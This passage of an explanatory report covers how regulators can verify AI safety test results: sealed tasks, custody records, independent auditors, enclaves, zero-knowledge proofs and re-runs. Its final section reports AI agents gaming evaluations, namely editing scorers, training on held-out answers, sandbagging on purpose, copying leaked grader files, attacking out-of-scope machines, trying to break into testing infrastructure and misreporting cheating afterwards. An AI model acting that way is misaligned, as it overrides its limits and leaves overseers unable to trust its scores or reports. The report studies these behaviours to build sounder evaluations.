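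Sealed test sets are already in use. AILuminate, the chatbot safety benchmark from the industry nonprofit MLCommons, has a hidden set of prompts and a separate practice set. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that tests models on unseen data, starting with models that handle both images and text.

Everyone then has to trust whoever holds the hidden prompts. According to Ghosh and colleagues, MLCommons's board members come from universities and small and large companies, and its contractors make most of the business and infrastructure decisions. Employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia helped write the benchmark paper. Their expertise is useful, but a sceptical regulator would want to know which of these employees can see the prompts.

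A sealed set also loses its secrecy with use, because if the model runs on the company's servers, the evaluator has to send the tasks there. *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out that developers who serve their own models to the Arena can collect every prompt sent to those models. A company could do the same with safety tasks and train its next model on them. The evaluator can avoid this by running the model on its own machines, if the company will hand it over, or by writing new tasks for each test.

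A *chain of custody*, like the one police keep for physical evidence, is a record of who held each item, for how long, and who received it next. In the intrusion test, the person running the testing machine would sign the transcripts over to the laboratory's archivist, who would sign them over to the scorer. Each recipient would check the hash. If the scorer finds that a transcript has changed, the record shows who had it when it changed, which discourages people from swapping or editing files between steps. The regulator must still trust the first holder, because the record doesn't cover what happened before it began. Having people from two organisations witness each handover makes her less dependent on any one of them.

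The chain of custody should also cover the model. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a form on which researchers record the version and access date of any model they use over the internet, because a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. For a model they can download, they record a hash of the exact weights. For a model used over the internet, the record still depends on the provider to report accurately which model was running on that date.

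### Auditors whom the company neither chooses nor pays

All these procedures can fail if the person carrying them out wants to please the company. The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. Auditors already had to be certified, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row and could lose their certification for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking the required measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

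Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days later.
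- In the second year, auditors' pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched the engineers'.

Near the end of the study, engineers also made surprise visits to factories still under the old rules. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, auditors there had reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

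The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people. The factories also responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the tampering probability, t, which is the chance that an auditor reports an illegal reading as legal. Under the old system, about 44% of readings were really over the limit, and auditors falsely reported 29% of all readings as passes, so t was about 65%. Under the new system, t was about 14%. The likelihood ratio of a reported pass therefore rose from about 1.5 to about 7. These estimates assume that auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal and that pollution stayed the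 same between the two visits, but modest errors in those assumptions could not explain such a large improvement.

Because the new rules were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on one another. Without remeasurement, a factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor, and without random assignment, auditors would still attract customers by being lenient. An auditor who is paid less than the measurements cost has a reason to invent them. The public must trust whoever assigns the auditors, manages the fund and repeats the measurements.

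### What carries over to AI tests

Remeasurement seems the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. A second laboratory could repeat a random fifth of all safety tests, using the same model version and fresh tasks of the same kind. A difference of one or two solved tasks would mean little, but a laboratory whose scores were consistently more favourable than the repeats would stand out after a few dozen tests. Companies could also pay a fixed levy into a central fund without choosing who receives the money.

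Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, whereas Brundage and colleagues list the need for more audit providers among the most urgent challenges for AI. The regulator's powers also matter. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's pollution board cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories, so the factories had good reason to clean up once the audits became accurate. An AI evaluator, by contrast, often needs the company's permission to begin.

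An auditor's independence also helps less if the company controls the equipment. In Gujarat, auditors could take samples from the chimney themselves, whereas an AI auditor usually has to access the model through the company's servers.

Preregistration is a weaker safeguard for AI than for medicine because AI tests are quick. A large drug trial takes years and is hard to run in secret before registration. A company can run many AI tests in an afternoon, so it can easily register a plan after seeing the results.

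*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses p-hacking by registering tests of models that nobody has released yet. *P-hacking* means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result, and researchers who use language models in their analysis can do it by switching models or settings. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026, they registered the datasets, configurations, exclusion rules, thresholds and criteria for including future models. They then ran the registered tests on the six eligible models released afterwards. An outside laboratory could use this method for safety tests. It offers less protection against the model's own developer, who may have the new model months before anyone else, so guarding against the developer would also require sealed tasks.

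### Current AI practice

Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed proposals for independent AI audits. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties to AI companies, and people who move between auditing and industry to wait before starting the new job. They also propose standard contract terms to make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor. They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI systems. These organisations could gain from more auditing, though they would also have to follow the stricter rules.

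Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels and recommend the lowest as a baseline for all frontier AI and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The levels depend largely on what the auditor can see and verify, so changing who pays the auditor would not by itself raise an audit to a higher level.

Official guidance is moving towards advance planning. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models, was open for comment until 31 March 2026. The developer of PRML, the file format for locking test criteria, says on Manifund that the draft compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration, and that Brundage and colleagues recommend preregistering evaluation protocols. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the NIST draft and comes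 from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start. If they refine the procedure between runs, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. It doesn't ask them to deposit the plan with anyone else, so an outsider would have to trust the evaluator's own dates.

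Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a database of public AI test results and found that the field for a preregistration link was empty for all 635 benchmarks. This is only weak evidence that few evaluators preregister in a way outsiders can see, because the field belongs to their own new format, which existing reports were not written to fit. The field for whether a benchmark is still maintained was also empty for all 635, although many of them clearly are maintained.

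The other count concerns Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a programme for testing AI applications that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. The developer of PRML read all 29 case studies published in 2025 and 2026 and could work out the decision rule in three of them. Only one stated a numerical threshold. The developer is seeking money for a tool that addresses this problem, but has published the method and the finding for each document, so anyone can check the count. Participants may have fixed thresholds in advance without publishing them, but a reader of the other 26 case studies can't tell what result would have counted as a failure.

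Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Differences in test settings could explain many of these gaps, but for most results nobody has published a second score that could reveal a gap.

### Planned tests and open-ended red-teaming

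*Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find out how it can cause harm. Red-teamers usually decide what to try next based on what has just worked, so a plan that fixed every prompt in advance would make them much less effective. Real attackers don't follow a registered plan either. The International Network leaves red-teaming out of its guidance.

Preregistration requires evaluators to distinguish *confirmatory* results, which come from a test they planned in advance, from *exploratory* results, which they found along the way. It doesn't require them to follow a script, and there is good reason not to require one. Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose such a protocol in *PREP-Eval v1.0* and apply it to red-teaming GPT-3 for false statements. Evaluators register their plan, pilot it and change it if necessary, then document and explain every change in the final report. Brundage and colleagues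 similarly want auditors to be free to adjust the scope of an audit as problems emerge.

An exploratory finding can be conclusive. If a red-teamer gets a model to write working ransomware and a colleague can repeat it, it doesn't matter that nobody planned the prompt. Estimates of how often an attack works need more care. Suppose a team tries 200 phrasings of a forbidden request, 20 times each, and every phrasing really works 30% of the time. There is a 64% chance that at least one phrasing will succeed 12 times or more, so the team could easily report an attack that works 60% of the time. Selecting the best result makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The team can correct the error by keeping that phrasing unchanged and testing it on new requests.

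The value of a claim that red-teamers found nothing depends on how hard they looked. The laboratory can register the number of people, their hours, their tools and their level of access without fixing the prompts in advance, and can promise to report every successful attack. The company then can't end the work early because the first week went well, and the regulator can judge whether, say, five people working for 200 hours each was a serious attempt.

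Exploratory work also uses up test material. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalised content, treated every case examined during development as diagnostic only. Before the formal test, the researchers fixed the dataset, scoring rules and stopping criteria, limited how many times they could modify the system, and committed to keeping the failed attempts. Once the formal dataset was revealed, they could not tune a later version on it and then present it again as independent evidence. A safety laboratory that follows the same rule will need new sealed tasks whenever the company has used the old ones to improve its model, and somebody other than the company should pay for them.

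## Proving that the reported result came from the committed model and test

The commitments in the week-long test don't prove to the regulator that the 40 hashed transcripts came from the model the company committed to on Monday. If the company had answered Thursday's requests with a weaker model, every commitment and hash would still match.

Someone checking the result needs evidence that the committed model wrote the transcripts when given the committed tasks. Special hardware can sign a record of what it ran, the company can supply a mathematical proof that the computation was done as claimed, or someone else can rerun part of the test.

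### Attested hardware

An *enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, which is meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing what happens inside.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an outsider can find out what an enclave is running. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The chip then signs the hashes to produce an *attestation*. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software they trust. They also send a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that the owner can't reuse an old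 attestation.

A matching hash means little unless somebody knows what the software does. Trask and colleagues therefore want most of the software to be public and to produce the same file whenever anyone builds it. Anyone could then rebuild it and compare hashes, and a mismatch found by one person would be enough to expose a substitution. The lowest layers, which belong to the chip maker, remain closed.

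Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves for safety tests. With the 40 intrusion tasks, their protocol would work like this:

1. The laboratory and the regulator agree on the tasks and the scoring code.
2. An enclave starts from a published software image, creates a new pair of keys, and publishes an attestation that covers the image and the public key.
3. The company and the laboratory each check the attestation. The company encrypts its model so that only this enclave can read it, and the laboratory does the same with its tasks and code.
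4. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the enclave's own software. It produces a single overall score.
5. The chip signs an attestation that binds the score to the hashes of the model, the tasks and the code, and the enclave publishes it in a transparency log.
6. Later, a second enclave serves the model to customers. It fetches the attestation from the log, hashes the model that the company loads, and shuts down if the hash is different.
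7. A customer sends an encrypted prompt and receives the reply with an attestation that links the prompt, the reply, the model and its test score.

If the company loaded a weaker model in step 3, its hash would not match the one the company committed to on Monday. If an administrator later changed the 7 to a 4, the signature would become invalid. But if an enclave releases only one number, the laboratory can't read the transcripts, so it could miss that a broken tool had caused most of the failures.

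Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which at the time had no graphics chips (GPUs). They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 for a GPU without an enclave. If the 40 intrusion tasks took 50,000 tokens each, the prototype would need almost 13 days and the GPU less than three hours.

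In *Attestable Audits*, inference in an enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU. The paper gives the figure as 21.7 times, but its price table shows that this is for an ordinary processor without an enclave, which cost $2.61. Most of the 48-fold difference comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave with a GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and Trask and colleagues, citing Nvidia, put the extra computing at under 5%.

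Memory limits also forced Schnabl and colleagues to *quantise* the model, or store its weights less precisely, with 4 bits each. Their protocol lets a company quantise a model inside an enclave and publish an attestation that the quantised version came from the fuller one, but the two can still behave differently. On a general-knowledge benchmark, the quantised version scored 51.4% and the fuller one 58.9%, though they also differed in how much text they could handle. A regulator shouldn't assume that both would solve the same number of intrusion tasks.

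### Trusting the chip maker

An attestation is trustworthy only if the chip that signs it is secure. Someone who extracts a genuine chip's signing secrets can sign a false result without running the test. Repeating the test in the same kind of enclave is subject to the 1/t limit, because the same weakness could falsify every run.

Researchers have broken enclaves several times. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that extract secrets from patterns in encrypted memory, disrupt an enclave with malicious interrupts, or give the processor false information about where data are stored. AMD, one of the main manufacturers, released a firmware update to counter the memory-location attack. AMD and Intel have said that their products are not meant to prevent some later attacks, which require physical access to the machine. That position is reasonable for a bank renting space in a distant data centre,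 but less reassuring when the company under test owns the building, so the regulator should prefer an enclave that the company can't physically access. She can also reject outdated firmware, since the attestation shows which version the chip is running.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on enclaves from several makers. Suppose a regulator requires matching results from two makers' enclaves, each with an independent 2% chance of being broken. A forger would have to break both, and the chance of both being broken is 0.04%. But breaking either one would leak the model or the tasks, and the chance of that rises from 2% with one enclave to almost 4% with two.

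### The double-blind pilot

Enclaves have now held a commercial model and an outsider's secret test at the same time. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the trial for Google DeepMind on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, running on an Nvidia H100 GPU in Google's cloud.

Two outside bodies tested a proprietary Google DeepMind model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used reserve prompts from MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind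 could not see the prompts or the replies. OpenMined, a nonprofit, wrote the software that coordinated the exchange. An earlier trial in 2024, by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only public material: the old open model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

Each side had to approve the other's code before it ran, even though the code might contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues proposed letting each side black out sensitive lines. The enclave would then check that the hidden lines used only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Gemini depended on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that some of Google's code was neither inspected nor checked against the list.

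The pilot is good evidence that a company can run a test without seeing the questions, which makes it harder to train a later model on them. It is weaker evidence that the reported result came from the committed model and test. People who rely on an enclave usually assume that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't conspire, but here the cloud provider was also the company under test. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders can't fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash. Trask and colleagues acknowledge both problems and plan to work on them.

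*Double Blind Evals* also doesn't describe a check that the weights loaded into the enclave were the ones Google's customers use. Signing the model's hash together with the score, as in *Attestable Audits*, would make this check possible.

Another weakness is that whoever launches the enclave can switch it off, so a company that launched it could end a test that was going badly. The regulator should ensure that every start is logged and count an unexplained shutdown as a fail.

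Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now slow such tests more than computing does. Model size will be harder to deal with, because the pilot fitted on one GPU and the largest models need many. They have not yet extended the method to a cluster.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

The company can use a *zero-knowledge proof* to show, without revealing the weights, that a committed model produced a particular reply. The regulator doesn't have to trust a chip maker.

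Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. If the company claims that A × B = C, the regulator can pick a random column of numbers r, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare the answer with C × r. This replaces one huge multiplication with three small ones. If she works with remainders after division by a prime of about two billion, a C with even one wrong entry will pass at most about once in two billion tries. Proof systems apply related random checks to every step of the model and combine them with commitments, so the regulator doesn't need A, B or C.

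To produce a cryptographic proof that a reply came from a particular model, the company first commits to the model's weights. It then runs the model and commits to all the intermediate values. The proof software generates random challenges by hashing the material committed so far, so the company can't choose convenient ones. Anyone can check the finished proof against the prompt, the reply and the commitment to the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zk-SNARKs* (South et al., 2024) applied this to testing by combining proofs of a model's individual outputs into a proof of its score. The following year, Schnabl and colleagues still considered the approach too slow, by orders of magnitude, compared with enclaves.

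The systems have improved greatly since then. In 2024 the best could prove that a reply came from a given model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November. Solberg's *Sable* (2026), which describes a competing system, reports that FlashProve has proved outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active for each token. FlashProve hides the weights, and a proof is about 19 megabytes.

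Proving a computation still takes much longer than running the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary installation needs to read the same text. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the original computation. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Sable proves 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Proving a test of 10,000 prompts, each totaling 4,096 tokens with its reply, would therefore cost about $640 and occupy the GPU for about 11 days. FlashProve processes about 111 tokens a second on one H100, so proving 4,096 tokens would cost about 3 cents if the chip rents for $3 an hour. By default, though, each FlashProve proof checks only one generated token.

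A few hundred dollars is little compared with the cost of a serious safety test. What the proofs leave out is a bigger obstacle.

Both systems prove computations by a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, but companies normally run models in *floating-point* arithmetic, which rounds after each step. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The proof therefore applies to a slightly different model from the one customers use, unless the company serves them the whole-number version.

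Sable also doesn't keep the tasks or the weights secret. The company runs the model itself, so it has to see the laboratory's tasks. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct the weights. Two tests of 10,000 prompts each would produce more than that, so Sable is suitable only for open-weight models.

The intrusion tasks are harder to verify because the model sends commands to a simulated network and reads the responses. A proof can show that the model wrote a certain command after reading "connection refused", but not that the network really refused the connection. The company could therefore feed the model false error messages until it gave up. To prevent this, the laboratory must run the network itself or get signed responses from it.

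Song tries to avoid the whole-number version by proving randomly chosen pieces of the real floating-point computation. This gives a looser guarantee, because at the default settings a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and make proving 6.6 times as much work. Song's main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took about 450 seconds.

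### Lighter proofs

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that is much faster but provides less certainty. The company commits to the trace with a Merkle tree. The checker then picks random paths through the model from its output back to its input, and the company reveals only the values on those paths and the weights that connect them. The checker can then see whether each value follows from the ones before it.

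On Llama-2-7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, and each opening took a small fraction of a millisecond. An older full proof system took 388.3 seconds for the same model. The lightweight proof was larger (3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes) but faster to check (12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds).

A check of a few paths can miss a false computation. The method assumes that different models' internal values differ so much that a company can't easily fake a matching trace. All the attacks that Anchuri and colleagues tried failed, but someone may still find a better one. The method is most useful when the company has to answer many checks and faces a penalty for being caught. If each check had only a 10% chance of exposing a substituted model, 44 independent checks would expose it with 99% probability. Answering a check reveals some of the model's weights, so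 a company that keeps its model secret would want to limit how many it answers.

### Re-running a random sample

A more direct method is to give the committed weights to an independent checker, who repeats part of the test. The company and the laboratory first commit to all the transcripts, and a public random number then determines which ones to repeat. The checker confirms that the hash of the weights matches Monday's commitment, loads them onto a machine that the company doesn't control, and reruns the selected transcripts with the recorded settings.

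If a fraction f of the records is false, n re-runs will include at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, 300 re-runs will catch at least one about 95% of the time. In a test of 10,000 prompts, that adds only 3% to the computing. But if the company has hidden just ten harmful replies among the 10,000, 300 re-runs will miss all ten about 74% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching at least one requires about 2,600 re-runs.

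Re-running only a sample of the 40 intrusion tasks saves little work. The company needs to falsify only three transcripts to report four solved tasks instead of seven. Re-running ten tasks would catch at least one of the three 59% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching one would require re-running 25, so the checker might as well repeat all 40. A company that used a weaker model throughout would be much easier to catch, since every transcript would be false.

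All this assumes that the checker can recognise a false record, which floating-point rounding makes difficult. For example, if a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 and 0.4 and then adds 100, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. If it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, it rounds back to 100 each time. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in an order that can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change a token, and Solberg points out that a single changed token alters everything after it.

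The method becomes much weaker if even a few honest records fail to match when someone repeats them. Suppose 1% do. The checker should expect three mismatches in 300 re-runs of an honest log, and about six if another 1% of the records are false. If she objects only after seven mismatches, she will wrongly accuse an honest company about 3% of the time, but her chance of catching one with 1% false records falls from 95% to 39%.

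One remedy is to make the computation repeatable. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, wrote GPU code that gives the same output however many requests the chip handles at once, though it reduced throughput by about 20%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has since reported that a similar library for its V4 model slows text generation only negligibly. The checker will usually still need the same type of chip and software version.

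The checker can also feed the recorded transcript back into the model and test whether, allowing for rounding, the model would have chosen each recorded token. An early difference then doesn't make the rest of the comparison useless. This is also faster, because a model processes existing text more quickly than it generates new text, and the transcript already contains the simulated network's responses. But the checker has to trust those responses, as with a zero-knowledge proof.

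A related method, TOPLOC, records a short fingerprint of the model's internal values during the original run. Someone who has the model can recompute the values and check statistically whether they are close enough to the fingerprint. Any tolerance for differences leaves room for small deliberate changes, so the regulator should ask how far a company could alter the model and still pass the check.

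Access is probably the hardest part. Song notes that the checker needs the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, which customers of a closed model never have. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret. A company might agree more readily to a re-run in a guarded room on its own premises, on a machine that the laboratory brings and leaves behind.

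### Whether customers get the tested model

Even a proven result may not apply to what the company sells. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found that outsiders can't currently link such a result to the product any of them sells.

Song lists ways in which a provider could quietly save money: using a smaller or more heavily quantised model, skipping layers, shortening the text the model can see, cutting its reasoning budget, changing its hidden instructions, or reusing an old answer. A hash of the weights exposes a smaller or quantised model if somebody checks which weights are running, but it doesn't expose a changed reasoning budget or different instructions. For dangerous capabilities, it is more worrying that a company could test a model with a small reasoning budget, which makes it look less capable, and then sell it with a large one. Monday's commitment should therefore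 include the reasoning budget, and somebody has to check the deployed service against everything in the commitment.

The customer enclave in *Attestable Audits* does this for the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes a commercial service that also covers the model's supporting software and standing instructions. Microsoft's Azure cloud runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a policy that lists the approved versions of all three. If the regulator's test report identified the same versions, a customer could match the report to the service.

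Zero-knowledge proofs could also cover deployment. Proving every reply would take far more computing, but the regulator could have the company commit to its replies and then demand proofs for a random one in 1,000. If a proof takes 80 times as much computing as the reply, this adds about 8% to the company's computing. A company that used another model for 1% of its replies would have about a 95% chance of being caught within 300,000 replies. The evidence can also help companies. Anthropic, for example, wants to detect substitution by attackers and by routing services, which pass customers' requests to different models.

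A company that changes its system's instructions every week will produce a weekly mismatch between the tested and deployed versions, though most of these changes will be harmless. The regulator has to decide in advance which changes require a new test, or people will soon ignore the mismatches. A system that behaves differently when it is being tested would also pass every check, because the tested and deployed versions are the same.

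If the company allows it, rerunning the whole of a small test of a closed model on an independent machine gives the regulator the simplest evidence. Otherwise, an enclave outside the company's control seems to be the best available substitute. For now, zero-knowledge proofs are better suited to open models and public prompts.

| | Attested hardware | Zero-knowledge proofs | Re-running a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
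| **What the regulator has to trust** | The chip maker, the enclave's software and its physical security | The mathematics and the proof software | The checker and the checker's machine |
| **Who sees the secrets** | Neither side needs to see the other's | The company sees the tasks; the weights can stay hidden | The checker sees the weights and the repeated tasks |
| **Cost** | Under 5% extra computing with a GPU, according to Trask and colleagues; about 48 times the GPU price in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues | 41 to 50 times the original computation in the system by Solberg | 3% extra computing for 300 of 10,000 records |
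| **Demonstrated on** | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion parameters | Any model whose weights the checker can obtain and run |
| **Main weakness** | One hardware flaw can undermine every test | The proven whole-number model differs from the usual one | Rare false records escape, and rounding causes false alarms |

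## When the tested system alters its own results

In the examples so far, the company has altered the result. A capable AI system can do this too, even if nobody at the company wants it to. In the intrusion test, the model types commands on a machine that the laboratory supplies, and it could find the program that counts solved tasks and change the count. The laboratory can prevent this by keeping the program and the log where the model can't reach them.

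The model could instead recognise the test and deliberately solve only three of the 40 tasks when it could have solved seven. Nobody has altered the log, so every hash matches, and the regulator correctly reads that the model solved three. She then approves a model that can break into corporate networks. This is called staged behaviour, and better protection of the log can't expose it because the log is already accurate.

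### Agents that could edit their own scores

Atinafu and Cohen measured how often AI agents tamper when they have the chance. They gave the agents three machine-learning jobs: predicting credit risk, labelling small images and judging the sentiment of sentences. In each job, the agent was told to raise a classifier's score on a held-out set of examples, and it could rewrite the program that trained the classifier. The scoring program and the held-out examples were in the same folder, so besides training a better classifier, the agent could edit the scoring program or let the classifier train on the held-out examples, which is known as *leakage*.

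The researchers tried four arrangements. They first ran scripted attacks to see what was possible. Then they let agents built on two small models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, do the jobs without any suggestion that they should cheat.

| Arrangement | Scripted edits to the scorer | Scripted leakage | Unscripted runs with a corrupted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | Always succeeded | Always succeeded | 50% |
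| Scoring with a protected copy | Always failed | Always succeeded | 0% |
| Held-out examples blocked during training | Always succeeded | Always failed | 50% |
| Both protections | Always failed | Always failed | 0% |

Each protection stopped one attack and left the other open. A laboratory that locks only its scorer can still report an inflated score for a classifier that trained on the answers, even though the score is calculated correctly.

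The unscripted agents tried to change the scoring in half of their runs, and protected scoring made those edits useless. Protected scoring also made the median run 25% to 31% longer. With a control agent that changed nothing, both protections together added only about 2%, so most of the extra time came from the repeated scoring and checks that the working agents triggered.

The figure of one half may reflect the design of the agents more than any general tendency to edit the scorer. It was exactly one half for both models, and Atinafu and Cohen pooled equal numbers of runs from two kinds of agent, so one kind may always have edited the scorer and the other never. The logs show no leakage attempts by the unscripted agents, but the logging could miss files that a separate process read.

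A mismatch between the reported and trusted scores does not prove tampering. The two scores differed in 11 of the control agent's 240 runs in the open arrangement, and Atinafu and Cohen recorded those runs as inconclusive. A laboratory therefore needs a log of the agent's edits as well as the two scores.

### How far the small models are a guide

TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters and the Qwen model has 7 billion, so their behavior is a poor guide to how often a leading model would tamper. The protection should carry over to leading models better than the tampering rate does, because edits to the agent's own folder can't change a score that a program outside the folder calculates, however capable the agent is. But a stronger agent may try to get out of the folder.

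In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 larger models on tasks with several steps, such as searching a server's logs for errors. Models exploited weaknesses in the test in 0% of runs (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9% of runs (DeepSeek-R1-Zero). Size can't explain the whole range, because DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but exploited weaknesses in only 0.6% of runs. The two differ in their later training, which for R1-Zero consisted of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for success.

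The larger models did use leaked answers. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file belonging to the grading software and copied the answers from it. Once Thaman removed the file, the same agent solved the task honestly. Simple precautions like this cut exploitation by 88% across the benchmark without making the models less successful. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, so a laboratory shouldn't assume that good conduct on easy tasks will continue on difficult ones.

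### Cheating in government tests

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In its cybersecurity tests, a model had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. AISI counted any action outside the task's scope or against its rules as cheating, whether or not the model intended to deceive.

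The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models tried to cheat, with 475 runs per model. GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of its runs, the highest rate, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, the lowest. The models searched the internet for solutions, probed the test software for answers or attacked machines that were not part of the exercise. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks how a company trains its model has a large influence on cheating.

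AISI calls these rates lower bounds because it used another language model to search the transcripts, and that model may have missed some attempts. The researchers checked the model against examples of cheating that people had found by hand, but this can't show how often the model misses cheating that people would also overlook.

When asked afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left it out too. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action in 40%. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

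A set-up mistake made one task impossible. The model working on it wrote and ran a program on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. A scorer's protection therefore depends on the barrier around it, and the people who build that barrier have to expect an attack from inside the test.

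AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and it knows of no case where undetected cheating inflated the results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found agents using leaked solutions and gaming the grader in its own tests. Human reviewers confirmed each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

Cheating can make a system look more dangerous or safer, depending on the test. Suppose a model can honestly solve three of the 40 intrusion tasks, and it cheats successfully on one in eight of the others. It will appear to solve seven or eight, and the regulator will see a fail. In a test where a high score counts as safe, such as one that asks an agent to build a security monitor, the same cheating would produce a false pass. The laboratory has to work out which way cheating would push each result before deciding how to count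 it.

### One model, three estimates

GPT-5.6 Sol's result varied more than twentyfold depending on how cheating was counted. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimated task length of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave an estimate of more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Discarding the cheating attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, but it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

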